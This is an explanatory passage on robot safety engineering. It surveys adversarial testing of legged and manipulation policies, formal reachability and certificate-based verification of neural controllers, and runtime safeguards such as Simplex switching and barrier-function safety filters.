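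The adversary made the simulated robot fall on flat ground by using false orientation readings and badly timed commands. The same attack made the real ANYmal lose its balance, and an automatic stop ended the run before the robot hit the floor. When the researchers limited the orientation errors to 2°, the robot stayed up in both simulation and reality. In simulation, any two types of disturbance together could cause a fall, but no single type could.

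Random tests missed such weaknesses. Four standard push tests caused no falls in 1,000 simulated trials of a simpler policy built with the published code of Rudin and colleagues. An adversary limited to the same 100 newtons along each axis made the robot fall every time. By the failure-free bound, 1,000 trials without a fall support a failure probability below 0.3%, but only for pushes chosen in the standard way, not for pushes that respond to the robot's movements.

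People also found it difficult to topple the simulated robot. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to try with joysticks, and only three succeeded.

The researchers trained the main policy further in simulation, replacing random disturbances with the adversary's attacks 5% of the time. A newly trained adversary then failed to make the robot fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5°, and the real robot also withstood the attacks. It followed speed commands about as accurately as before.

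Another of their experiments shows why one successful round of retraining is not enough. They deliberately trained a policy without sideways pushes. The first adversary toppled the robot by pushing it to the left. After retraining, the robot resisted those pushes better, but a second adversary toppled it by pushing it to the right. Further retraining improved its resistance to pushes in both directions.

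Shi and colleagues also toppled a simulated Unitree A1 that used a conventional controller based on equations of motion, so the problem is not limited to neural networks.

### Red-teaming of manipulation policies

Red-teaming means looking for weaknesses as an opponent would. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for object shapes that a robot arm could not handle. Their program moves selected points on a digital model of an object, tests the policy on each new shape in a simulator, keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates, and alters them again.

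The researchers then printed some of the shapes in plastic. A real robot arm succeeded in 90% of insertions with the original plug, but in only 22.5% with one altered plug and 55% with another, over 40 trials each for the altered plugs. In grasping tests, altering the object's shape lowered the success rate from 80% to 30% for a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver, with 20 trials per altered object.

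Further training in simulation on each altered plug raised the real-world success rates to 90% and 82.5%. In simulation, the policy trained on one of the altered plugs fell from 96% to 87.5% success on the original plug, although Goel and colleagues say that the further training did not harm performance there. A policy repaired this way therefore needs to be tested again on the original task too.

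In the simulated grasping test, random changes to the same points reduced the success rate by an average of 65% relative to the original rate, compared with 76% for the guided search. A guided search adds much less when failures are this common than it did for the humanoid that fell once in 110,000 runs.

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tried to predict which changes to a scene would break a policy without running the robot in the changed scene:

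1. An image-editing model alters photographs from ordinary runs, for example by changing the lighting or adding a person near the table.
2. The policy's network processes each edited image, and the program measures how far the network's internal representation is from those of familiar images.
3. The program flags images beyond a set distance. It chooses that distance so that the share of ordinary images it flags matches the policy's known failure rate, about 35%.
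4. The predicted success rate for a change is the share of edited images that the program does not flag.

They checked the predictions in more than 500 real trials, with 12 changes and two grasping policies. Predicted and real success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7. Each real rate came from only about 20 trials, so chance alone would produce an average error of up to 9 points. Chance could therefore explain most of the 10-point difference but not the 19-point one.

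The rankings were useful because the results were hard to guess. Changing the height of the table cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing nearby made little difference. The researchers then collected about 100 new demonstrations under each of the three changes predicted to lower performance most. Further training on these demonstrations raised success rates under those changes by a factor of two to seven.

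The method uses only the first images of a run, so it cannot predict a mistake that develops later. Video models can simulate the run. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a team at Google DeepMind edited scenes to include hazards and generated eight-second videos of the robot's behavior. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. In another video, it closed a laptop with scissors lying inside. The team reproduced both failures with real props.

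These examples show that the policy can behave unsafely, but not how often it does. For ordinary changes to a scene, the video model's predicted success rates correlated well with the real ones (0.86) but were consistently too low. Objects also sometimes appeared from nowhere in the videos.

*RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between video-based and real evaluations, but this measures agreement on performance rather than success in finding rare failures. *StressDream* (2026) steers a video model towards failures described in words, which ordinary generation may miss. Steering could also make the model generate failures that real physics would prevent, so testers need to confirm what it shows. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a video simulator tuned on familiar policies may misjudge a policy that reaches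 new states, and a search for failures tends to produce such states.

### What an empty search shows

Engineers need to reproduce a simulated failure on the real robot before it can refute a claim that the robot never fails, because a simulator's errors can create failures as well as hide them. One failure can refute a claimed rate, such as one drop in 10,000 hours, only if the engineers also know how likely the conditions that caused it were.

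A search that finds nothing supports a safety claim only for the conditions it covered. When the adversary of Shi and colleagues controlled only the orientation readings, it caused no falls. A tester could truthfully have reported that the policy survived a search over orientation errors of up to 3°, even though the robot would still have been vulnerable to the same errors combined with badly timed commands. The adversary also did not alter the policy's 208 measurements of terrain height. Similarly, the image-editing method of Majumdar and colleagues cannot find failures caused by heavier objects that look the same.

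A search can also miss failures within the conditions it covers, because an adversary tends to settle on one strategy each time it is trained. Shi and colleagues found other failures by changing the adversary's reward. One version made the robot's body hit its own front leg, and another overloaded a knee motor. Testers can also check a search by running it on a policy with a known weakness, such as the one trained without sideways pushes. If the search misses that weakness, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none. Even a search that passes this check may miss some cases, since only exhaustive verification can guarantee that every case is covered.

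### Whether implausible disturbances should count

Shi and colleagues exclude disturbances such as a force of 10,000 newtons on a 50-kilogram robot, because we learn nothing about ordinary use from a fall under that force. Uesato and colleagues allow only starting conditions that could also arise in random testing. Such limits keep a search relevant, but they can determine its result, as the difference between 2° and 3° did for ANYmal.

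Good evidence supports the 3° limit. Motion-capture measurements showed orientation errors of almost 3° on a flat indoor floor, and errors tend to grow on rough or slippery ground. But the adversary also chose when each error occurred, and a sequence of errors and commands timed to cause a fall may be much rarer than a single error of that size. Shi and colleagues call the risk "non-negligible" but do not estimate its probability. Their result refutes a claim that the policy always stays upright with errors of up to 3°, but it does not show how often the policy would fall on a work site.

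A disturbance that someone could cause deliberately shouldn't be dismissed just because it rarely happens by accident. For example, a person with access to the robot's commands could send a harmful sequence.

Failures that no policy could prevent still matter, because they may require changes other than retraining. If a worker stumbles into the robot's arm faster than any motor can respond, the employer may need a barrier or a lower speed limit. Testers should therefore record every failure they find and state whether it occurred within the robot's operating conditions. Even an unlikely failure within those conditions counts against a claim that the robot is always safe. A failure outside them shows how far conditions can change before the robot becomes dangerous.

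## Mathematical proof about learned controllers

A proof can rule out failure across a whole set of conditions, including those that no trial or search reached. A proof about a learned controller usually shows that the controller keeps the modelled robot out of the unsafe states for a given time, from every starting state in a given set and under every allowed disturbance.

An engineer has to define each part of that statement. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, write the possible next states of a robot in state $x$ as

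$$\text{next}(x)=\{\,x+(F(x)+u(x)+\epsilon)\,\delta \;:\; \epsilon\in E\,\}$$

Here $F$ contains the robot's equations of motion, $u$ is the neural network, $\delta$ is the length of a time step and $E$ is the set of allowed disturbances. The proof starts from a set of states $I$, applies this rule to all of them at once for $T$ steps, and checks that none of the resulting sets contains an unsafe state. The result holds for every state in $I$ and every disturbance in $E$, so the proof doesn't require estimates of how likely each one is.

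### Reachability on a two-neuron network

Reachability analysis calculates the reachable set, which contains all the states a system can get into from its starting states. An invented controller with two neurons shows how this works. Let $x$ be the distance, in decimetres, from a robot's hand to the point where it should stop. A guard stands half a decimetre beyond that point, so the hand hits the guard if $x$ falls to −0.5. The network sets the hand's velocity $u$ in decimetres a second:

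$$z_1=\max(0,x),\qquad z_2=\max(0,x-1),\qquad u=-2z_1+z_2$$

The hand keeps this velocity for half a second, which gives $x'=x+0.5u$. Suppose it starts somewhere between 1 and 2. The simplest method tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity:

1. The first neuron's output lies between 1 and 2, and the second neuron's output lies between 0 and 1.
2. The lowest velocity combines $z_1=2$ with $z_2=0$, which gives −4. The highest combines $z_1=1$ with $z_2=1$, which gives −1.
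3. The lowest new position combines $x=1$ with $u=-4$, which gives −1. The highest combines $x=2$ with $u=-1$, which gives 1.5.

The calculated range, −1 to 1.5, includes the guard. But the hand can't hit it, because steps 2 and 3 combine values that can't occur together. The first neuron outputs 2 only when $x=2$, and then the second neuron outputs 1 rather than 0. For every starting point between 1 and 2, the true velocity is $-x-1$ and the new position is $(x-1)/2$, which lies between 0 and 0.5.

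The calculated range is an over-approximation. It contains every position the hand can reach, along with some that it cannot. If an over-approximation contains no unsafe states, the modelled robot is safe. If it does contain some, as here, the result is inconclusive. The extra width also feeds into the next step:

| Steps | True range | Calculated range | Calculated width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
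| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −2.5 to 1.75 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 0 | −4.25 to 2.125 | 6.375 |

The hand stops exactly where it should after two steps, while the calculated range keeps growing.

If the verifier splits the starting range into quarters and handles each separately, the four results together span −0.25 to 0.75, which proves that the first step is safe. This takes little computation for one coordinate, but dividing every coordinate of a humanoid's 70-number state into four would produce 4<sup>70</sup> pieces, about 10<sup>42</sup>.

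Linear bound propagation avoids some of this splitting by recording how each neuron's output depends on the input. In the first step of the example, both neurons' outputs are linear over the whole range, so the method gives the exact answer. If a neuron might be on or off, the method encloses its output between two straight lines. For an input $y$ between −1 and 1, for instance, $\max(0,y)$ lies between 0 and $(y+1)/2$. At $y=0$ the upper line is too high by 0.5, and such gaps accumulate from layer to layer.

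A solver can instead use a yes-or-no variable for whether each neuron is on. This represents the network exactly, but each neuron whose state is undecided can double the number of combinations to consider.

### Working forwards and backwards

FABRIC, the method of Akinwande and colleagues, reduces the number of forward steps by calculating forwards from the starting states for most of the period and backwards from the unsafe states for the rest. The backward sets contain every state from which some allowed disturbance could lead to an unsafe state. If the forward sets contain no unsafe states and the last of them does not overlap the backward sets, the robot stays safe throughout.

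A proof that the robot reaches a goal requires a backward set that contains only states from which the robot gets there under every disturbance. The calculated set may therefore omit some of these states, but it must not include any others.

The researchers tested FABRIC on models of a cart, a car and a rotating aircraft. The car model has four state variables, and its largest controller has one layer of 1,000 neurons. FABRIC took about 13 minutes to prove that the car reaches its goal and avoids an obstacle over ten seconds of motion, while forward analysis alone took 49 minutes. The aircraft model has six state variables, and its controllers have up to three layers of 128 neurons. Forward analysis took up to two hours to cover one second of its motion. FABRIC took about twice as long to prove both properties, so its backward calculation does not always save time.

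Each proof also covers only a small starting region. The car starts in a square 0.05 units wide, inside an operating area 24 units wide. Covering the area would take 230,400 such squares, even with a single narrow range of starting angles and speeds.

Two correct methods can also differ greatly in precision. Akinwande and colleagues calculated backward sets for the aircraft with FABRIC's method and with an earlier one. The earlier method produced a set with about 2,900 times the volume, partly because it ran out of time. Both sets were valid over-approximations, but the larger one was much more likely to overlap the starting states and make the result inconclusive.

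### Reachable sets with 72 coordinates

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, represent a reachable set by a centre, a table of linear terms and a small interval for everything else:

$$x = c + Az + r, \qquad r\in I$$

The entries of $z$ represent the starting state and the time. For 72 coordinates, $A$ has 72 × 73 = 5,256 entries, which a graphics processor can handle easily. $A$ records how coordinates vary together, which the two-neuron calculation lost. An earlier tool that propagates intervals gave infinitely large sets in up to 95% of its tests on a drone.

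Their largest test was a simulated swarm of six drones, each described by 12 numbers and drawn towards the centre of the swarm by a spring-like force. Calculating two seconds of flight took 0.2 seconds. On average, the resulting position ranges were 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 random simulations. For a flat arm with ten joints and 40 state numbers, the ranges for the arm's tip were 1.8 to 2 times as wide as the simulated ones over one second. Dividing the starting set into 512 parts reduced this to about 1.5 times. (Random simulations underestimate the true range, so the method is somewhat more precise than these ratios suggest.)

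A state of 72 numbers is slightly larger than that of a 29-joint humanoid, so the size of the state does not by itself rule out reachability analysis. But drones in free flight move smoothly, without the abrupt changes that occur when a humanoid's feet land or slip. The main account of these two tests also does not mention a neural controller. In longer tests of a single drone with a neural controller, 42% of the calculated sets grew to infinite size, and splitting the sets reduced this to 24%.

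The method can also make a policy easier to verify. During training, Shen and Chou penalized large reachable sets as well as poor tracking. The networks performed slightly worse at their task, but their reachable sets were much smaller. Developers who want to prove something about a policy would therefore do better to plan for the proof before training it.

### Lyapunov certificates

Reachability analysis covers a limited time because the sets of states it computes grow. A proof that uses a certificate can cover unlimited time, and it consists of checking certain conditions on a single function at every state in a region.

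A Lyapunov function $V$ shows that a robot settles at a target state $x^{\ast}$. It works like height in a bowl, with the target at the bottom:

$$V(x^{\ast})=0,\qquad V(x)>0 \;\text{ and }\; V(\text{next}(x))<V(x)\;\text{ for every other } x \text{ in the region}$$

The robot must also be unable to leave the region. In continuous time, the last condition, that $V$ decreases, becomes $\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x)<0$, where $f$ gives the rate of change of the state under the policy.

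For the two-neuron controller, we can use $V(x)=|x|$. From any point between 0 and 1, the hand moves to 0. From a point $x$ between 1 and 2, it moves to $(x-1)/2$, which is closer to the target. The conditions therefore hold from 0 to 2, so the hand settles from anywhere in that range. This certificate covers all time, even though the range proof failed after one step.

Below zero, both neurons output 0 and the hand stays where it is, so $V$ does not fall. If someone pushes the hand 0.1 past its stopping point, the network never brings it back. A verifier that reported $x=-0.1$ as a counterexample would have found a real fault in the controller, one that tests starting between 1 and 2 would miss.

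### Barrier certificates and how a solver checks them

A barrier function $B$ shows that a robot stays safe, whether or not it settles. $B$ must be negative at every unsafe state, and the robot must be unable to leave the set where $B$ is zero or more. For a robot that moves according to $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, with command $u$, the second requirement holds if

$$\nabla B(x)\cdot f(x)+\max_{u}\,\nabla B(x)\cdot g(x)\,u+\alpha(B(x))\ge 0 \quad\text{whenever } B(x)\ge 0$$

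The first two terms are the rate at which $B$ changes under the most favourable command. The function $\alpha$ is increasing and equals zero when $B$ is zero, so $B$ may fall quickly when it is large but not at all when it reaches zero. Suppose $B$ is the distance in metres from a robot's hand to a protective boundary around a person, and $\alpha(B)=B$ with time in seconds. The hand may then approach at up to 0.4 metres a second when it is 0.4 metres away and up to 0.05 metres a second when it is 0.05 metres away. At the boundary it must not approach at all.

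This condition shows that a safe command exists in every state, but not that a learned policy will choose it. To prove that the policy is safe, an engineer has to replace the maximum with the policy's command. Otherwise, a safety filter has to enforce a safe command while the robot is running.

Finding a suitable $B$ is hard, so researchers often train a neural network to serve as the barrier function. A solver then searches for a counterexample, which is a state where $B$ is at least zero and either the state is unsafe or the inequality fails. If the solver shows that none exists, the proof is complete. If it finds one, the researchers can add that state to the training data, retrain the network and check again.

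The usual solvers reason about the exact formulas, which becomes slow as the network grows. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, use linear bounds instead:

1. They divide the state space into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in more dimensions.
2. For each shape, they enclose the barrier network, its gradient and the robot's equations of motion between linear functions.
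3. They combine these bounds into a linear lower bound on the left side of the inequality. A linear function is lowest at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to cover the whole shape.
4. If the bounds prove neither that the condition holds nor that it fails, they cut the shape across its longest edge and check both halves.

They verified all six of their test networks. The two that the conventional solver dReal could also verify took them 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with about 11 and 30 minutes for dReal. Verification time depended on more than network size. Their largest network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, took 145 seconds, while the longest proof, for a network with only two layers of 64 neurons, took 36 minutes and required checking three million regions.

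Each test system has two to four state variables, and the neural network in each test is the certificate, not a policy. The study is evidence that researchers can now verify larger certificates, but not that they can verify a walking or grasping policy with 98 inputs.

### Hamilton-Jacobi analysis

Hamilton-Jacobi analysis calculates how close to failure the robot could come from each state in the worst case. The engineer first defines a function $l(x)$ that is positive at safe states and zero or negative at failures, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. For a robot with a fixed policy, the value function is the lowest $l$ that any allowed disturbance $d$ and sensing error $e$ could cause between time $t$ and the end time $T$:

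$$V(x,t)=\min_{d,\,e}\;\min_{\tau\in[t,T]} l(x(\tau))$$

If $V$ is positive, the modelled robot stays safe until $T$. (This $V$ is not a Lyapunov function, though both usually have the same letter.) A computer calculates it backwards on a grid of states. At the end time, $V(x,T)=l(x)$. For each earlier step of length $\Delta t$,

$$V(x,t)\approx\min\big(l(x),\;\min_{d,\,e}V(x_{\text{next}},\,t+\Delta t)\big)$$

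Suppose a rover is 2 metres from a rock, and the worst combination of disturbance and sensing error would take it to a state with a value of 0.3. Its present value is then also 0.3, despite its distance from the rock. To find the safest possible controller instead of checking an existing one, engineers also take the maximum over the robot's commands. The grid introduces small numerical errors, which a strict proof would have to bound.

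*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies this method to robots that misjudge their own position. One example is an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres a second and uses a neural network to estimate its position and heading from camera images. The aircraft fails if it moves 10 metres or more from the centreline. The calculation used three state variables and about a million grid points, and took at most two seconds to cover 20 seconds of taxiing.

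The researchers measured the network's errors on simulated runway images. They could prove the aircraft safe as long as the network's errors stayed within a bound that covered 99.68% of those images. With a slightly wider bound, the original steering settings failed, though other settings passed. About one test image in 300 lies outside the bound, so at an assumed ten images a second, an error would exceed it about every half minute. The proof then no longer rules out the aircraft leaving the runway, although a single large error would not necessarily cause that.

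In their other example, a rover drives in the dark, and its position estimate becomes less certain the longer its headlights are off. Calculating bounds on the commands from the rover's neural controller took about 30 minutes for a grid of 100 million combinations of state and time. Computing the value function then took about 20 seconds.

Lin and colleagues also tried random testing on the conventional controller that the rover's network imitates. They simulated 10,000 runs from each grid state with random sensing errors, and still missed many states from which the worst errors would cause a crash. The estimates had settled after a tenth of the runs, so more runs would probably have made little difference. Random sampling seldom combines the dangerous errors in the right order, as with the attacks by the adversary that Shi and colleagues trained to topple ANYmal.

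In a simpler rover test, Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV 2.0, a popular tool that propagates sets. The region NNV marked as unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as theirs, and the ratio rose over longer periods. A grid avoids much of the accumulated over-approximation, but only for systems with few coordinates.

### The dimension problem

With ten points per state variable, a grid for three variables has 1,000 points, and a grid for six has a million. A drone with 12 state variables needs a trillion points, and a humanoid with 70 needs 10<sup>70</sup>. A computer that updated a billion billion points every second would take about 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> years to update each of the humanoid's grid points once. Ten points per variable is also coarse, since Lin and colleagues used about 100.

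The table lists the largest or slowest cases from these studies. The times come from different computers and cover different properties, so they show only the rough scale of each problem.

| Study and system | State numbers | Neural network verified | Motion covered | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertovec and colleagues, standard test systems | 2 to 4 | Barrier function, up to layers of 128, 256 and 128 | Unlimited | 1.7 seconds to 36 minutes |
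| Lin and colleagues, rover with one obstacle | 3 | Controller, two layers of 128 | A few seconds | About 27 seconds |
| Akinwande and colleagues, car | 4 | Controller, one layer of 1,000 | 10 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Akinwande and colleagues, aircraft rotation | 6 | Controller, three layers of 128 | 1 second | 2 hours |
| Shen and Chou, six drones | 72 | None mentioned | 2 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

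None of these systems is a legged robot or a multi-fingered hand. The proofs about neural controllers in the table cover robots with at most six state variables. Policies for walking and in-hand reorientation control 12 to 29 joints while their contacts with the ground or an object change. These results do not support a claim that anyone has proved such a policy safe on a full robot.

### Proofs about a simpler model

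Engineers can get around the dimension problem by proving properties of a simplified model. For walking, they often represent the whole robot as a single mass on a light leg, which lets them describe it with a handful of numbers instead of 70. They then have to bound how far the real robot departs from the model.

For the box-lifting robot, a model might contain only the position and velocity of one hand. Suppose a proof shows that the modelled hand stays at least 30 cm from a person, and that the real hand always stays within 5 cm of the modelled one. The real hand then stays at least 25 cm away. (The elbow needs its own proof, because the model leaves it out.)

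The kind of guarantee depends on where the 5 cm comes from. If the engineers derive it from the full equations of motion for every permitted state, the result is still a proof. If they instead measure 299 lifts and never see a difference above 5 cm, the guarantee is probabilistic, because the failure-free bound shows only with 95% confidence that the difference exceeds 5 cm in fewer than 1% of lifts.

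### Small networks that mimic large ones

A camera image contains thousands of numbers, and nobody can write down equations for how each pixel changes as the robot moves. Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, therefore verify small networks in place of the large one that processes the images:

1. They train one or more small networks to reproduce the large network's commands, using the robot's true position and speed instead of images. Training also limits how sharply the output can change with the input, which keeps over-approximation down.
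2. They calculate the reachable sets of the robot under each small network.
3. They run the large and small networks from the same random starting states and record the greatest difference in each pair of runs.
4. They enlarge the reachable sets to allow for that difference, then check whether the enlarged sets lie within the goal.

Step 3 uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. The researchers sort the differences from $k$ pairs of runs and choose the one with rank

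$$r=\lceil (k+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

With 99 pairs and a permitted risk $\alpha$ of 5%, this bound is the 95th smallest difference. A new run from a randomly chosen starting state has at least a 95% probability of staying within the bound.

The result is therefore probabilistic, even though step 2 is an exact proof about the small network. It holds for at least 95% of randomly chosen starting states rather than all of them, and the few that fail could all lie in one corner of the starting region. A low risk also requires many runs. The method needs at least 999 pairs for a risk of one in 1,000, and 599,999 for the one-in-600,000 failure rate required of the box-lifting robot, so the proof about the small network saves no testing when failures must be very rare.

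Geng and colleagues applied the method to a pendulum, a car on a hill and a pole balanced on a cart. They assumed that a given state always produces the same image, which would not hold in a warehouse where the lighting changes and people walk past the camera. They planned to check this assumption by adding random noise to the state before generating the image, but such noise does not reproduce a new shadow or an unfamiliar object.

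### Neural value functions corrected by sampling

A neural network can also replace the grid in Hamilton-Jacobi analysis. Geng and colleagues mention one such method, DeepReach, which has extended the analysis to systems with tens of state variables. The network learns to approximate the value function at randomly chosen states, which avoids storing 10<sup>70</sup> values. But the network may wrongly give a positive value to a state from which the robot would crash.

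Engineers can correct for this with simulated runs. They raise the value a state must have to count as safe, then draw fresh random states above that threshold and simulate the robot from each one. If no run fails, the failure-free bound limits the share of these states that lead to failure, provided the simulation includes the disturbances the robot will face. That condition is hard to meet because random disturbances may miss the worst ones, as they did for the rover.

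This guarantee is also probabilistic. A network with it is much more useful than an unchecked one, but the guarantee lacks the main advantage of a proof, which is ruling out all exceptions. A purely statistical bound from simulation would give a similar assurance without a value function. Engineers can, however, use the value function to identify dangerous states and design a safer controller.

### When the model is wrong

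A proof that ANYmal stays upright in a model with perfect motors would not have prevented the falls that Hwangbo and colleagues saw on the real robot.

Formal-methods researchers reply that a proof can include the model's errors. The engineer adds them to the disturbance set $E$, and the result holds for every error within the set's limits. Lin and colleagues make the same argument about perception. They note that the limits can always be made wide enough to contain every error the robot meets, though wider limits make the result more cautious.

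This answer is sound in principle, but wide limits make the reachable sets grow faster. Published examples often use very narrow limits. In the FABRIC tests, the only disturbance to the car is a change in acceleration of up to 0.0001 units, and the aircraft has none. Those tests measure how fast the verification method runs, and provide little evidence that it would succeed with the friction, load and motor errors of a real robot.

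Somebody also has to test real equipment to measure the limits. Shen and Chou state that their planner's guarantees hold for the learned model of the robot's motion. They suggest using conformal prediction to allow for the model's errors, which would make the guarantees probabilistic.

### When contact makes the motion jump

Many verification methods assume that a small change in the state causes a small change in the motion. Vertovec and colleagues, for instance, bound how fast the slopes of the equations of motion change, and use that bound to enclose the equations between linear functions. When a foot hits the ground, its velocity changes almost instantly, so no useful bound exists at that point.

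Engineers can describe such motion with a hybrid model, which has separate equations for each contact pattern and rules for switching between them. Reachability analysis also works for hybrid models, but the number of cases can grow quickly. If some states in the reachable set have the foot on the ground and others have it just above it, the verifier must follow both possibilities. After ten such uncertain contacts, there could be 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 sequences to follow.

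Another approach replaces the sudden jump with a steep but smooth curve and treats the difference as a model error. *Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes* does this for a model of an Allegro hand and a cube. Reachability analysis can therefore be used with contact, but the error limits have to cover the smoothing as well as the model's other errors.

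Shen and Chou avoided contact equations by learning a model of a T-shaped block from recorded pushes. They used the model to plan pushes on a real robot, and computed a reachable set for each plan. This is encouraging for contact tasks, although the block slid on a table, so the task did not test whether the robot could avoid dropping an object.

### What "gently" means

"Handle the cup gently" is a clear instruction to a person, but a verifier needs a formula. In the form of temporal logic that Manganaris and colleagues describe for measured quantities, every basic condition compares a number with a threshold, and operators such as "always" and "eventually" can have time limits. An engineer might write

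$$\Box\,(\text{held}\Rightarrow \text{grip force}\le 4)\;\wedge\;\Diamond_{[0,10]}\,(\text{cup on table})$$

Suppose a specification requires that the grip force never exceeds 4 newtons while the robot holds a cup, and that the cup is on the table at some point within ten seconds. A robot could satisfy both conditions and still crush a paper cup at 3 newtons, spill the coffee or set the cup down hard enough to crack it. The engineer can add a rule against each of these failures, but only after thinking of it. The robot also has to detect correctly that it is holding the cup.

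Manganaris and colleagues acknowledge that behaving "as desired" is ambiguous, and see a formal specification as the way to remove that ambiguity. They argue that rewards and demonstrations are worse because they leave the intended behavior partly unstated and express requirements that extend over time less clearly. A formula can also be incomplete, but other people can see what it omits. Even when a proof is infeasible, a formula is useful because a falsification program can search for runs that violate it.

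That reply is convincing for requirements that people can measure, such as a speed limit near a person. It is weaker for gentleness, because a threshold that suits one cup may be wrong for the next. Even simple specifications need checking. In the cart-pole test by Vertovec and colleagues, the safety requirement limits the cart's position but does not require the pole to stay upright. The published description of the FABRIC car gives a starting speed of about 1.5 and an operating range of −1 to 1, although the method requires the starting states to lie inside that range. This is probably a misprint, but if an engineer entered the wrong limit, a solver might not detect it.

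An engineer could prove that a modelled robot hand stays within a force limit when handling a cup. The proof would cover one known way to break the cup. Trials judged by people could estimate how often the robot handles it badly in other ways, such as by spilling or moving awkwardly.

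## Protection while the robot runs

Engineers can pair a learned policy with a simpler, checkable component that monitors the robot and overrides the policy when its commands become dangerous. The proof then has to cover the added component, the model of the robot and the sensors, but not the policy's neural network.

### A capable controller and a trusted backup

The Simplex arrangement, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, has three parts:

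- **A capable controller** runs most of the time. Here it is the learned policy, and it needs no proof.
- **A backup controller** may be slow and clumsy. Engineers must prove that it keeps the robot safe from every state in a specified set, the recoverable set.
- **A switching rule** gives control to the backup. Engineers must prove that it switches while the robot is still in the recoverable set, whatever the policy does before the next check.

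Suppose a cart is moving towards a wall, and its brakes can slow it at 2 metres per second squared. The backup brakes as hard as it can. From speed $v$ the cart stops within $v^2/4$ metres, which is 0.25 metres at 1 metre a second. The switching rule needs a larger distance because the policy could accelerate between checks. If the checks are 0.1 seconds apart and the policy accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the cart would travel 0.11 metres before the next check, reach 1.2 metres a second and need another 0.36 metres to stop. At 1 metre a second, the rule must therefore switch to the backup while the wall is still at least 0.47 metres away.

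This proof assumes that the brakes work as specified. If a wet floor halves the braking, the cart needs 0.5 metres to stop from 1 metre a second. The backup also needs its own access to the motors, in case the policy's software crashes. If the policy and the switching rule use the same camera, both can fail when the camera misses an obstacle.

### Changing a command as little as possible

A safety filter corrects individual commands instead of handing over control. *CBF-RL* (2025) describes the usual form, which makes the smallest change that satisfies a safety constraint. With the barrier condition introduced earlier, the filter solves

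$$u^{*}=\arg\min_{u}\,\|u-u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla B(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\alpha(B(x))\ge 0$$

If the policy's command already meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone.

For the cart, let $d$ be the distance to the wall and $u$ the commanded acceleration towards it. The highest speed from which the cart can still stop is $2\sqrt d$, so we can use $B=2\sqrt d-v$. With $\alpha(B)=B$, the condition becomes

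$$u\le (2\sqrt d-v)-\frac{v}{\sqrt d}$$

The table shows the filter's output when the cart moves at 1 metre a second and the policy commands an acceleration of 1.

| Distance to the wall | Highest permitted acceleration | Filter's output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1 m | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 m | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 m | −2 | −2 |

The last row shows full braking, and the filter never has to brake harder than that. As long as $B$ is not negative, $v$ is at most $2\sqrt d$, so the right side of the condition cannot fall below −2. A safe command therefore always exists for this cart.

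Showing that a safe command exists is harder when a robot must avoid a wall and a person while keeping its balance, because the constraints together may rule out every command. *FAITH* (2026) addresses this feasibility problem for systems with many dimensions, including humanoids.

### A fast robot with a learned backup

He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Agile But Safe*, built a switch of this kind for the four-legged Unitree Go1. An agile policy drives the robot towards a goal, at up to 3.1 metres a second in real-world tests. A second network estimates whether the agile policy will reach the goal without a collision. When the estimate crosses a threshold, a recovery policy takes over and follows a velocity command. A program chooses the command that brings the robot closest to the goal while keeping the estimate on the safe side of the threshold.

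The researchers tested each method in simulation with eight obstacles in an area of 5.5 by 4 metres. They trained three policies per method and ran each one 10,000 times.

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average speed when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Agile policy with recovery policy | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
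| One policy trained with a limit on collisions | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |

Adding the recovery policy cut collisions by about three-quarters. The share of runs that reached the goal hardly changed, because many more runs ended in a timeout, which is better for people near the robot than a collision.

On the real robot, the full system succeeded in nine or ten of its ten runs at each of three sites. Nine successes in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 55% to 99.7%.

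This system lacks the proofs that Simplex requires. The recovery policy, the network behind the switching rule and the network that converts camera images into distances are all learned. The safety estimate also predicts whether the agile policy will fail, not whether the recovery policy can still prevent a collision. The estimate's quality depends on details of training. When He and colleagues labelled the moments before a collision as safe or unsafe, instead of with gradually rising values, the collision rate with the recovery policy was 14.7% rather than 5.7%.

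The one real collision in a dim corridor happened because the vision network missed an object. The agile policy and the safety estimate both depend on that network, so the switch could not prevent the collision. The researchers also trained the estimate with only stationary obstacles, and warn that an object may hit the robot if it moves faster than the robot can under the recovery policy.

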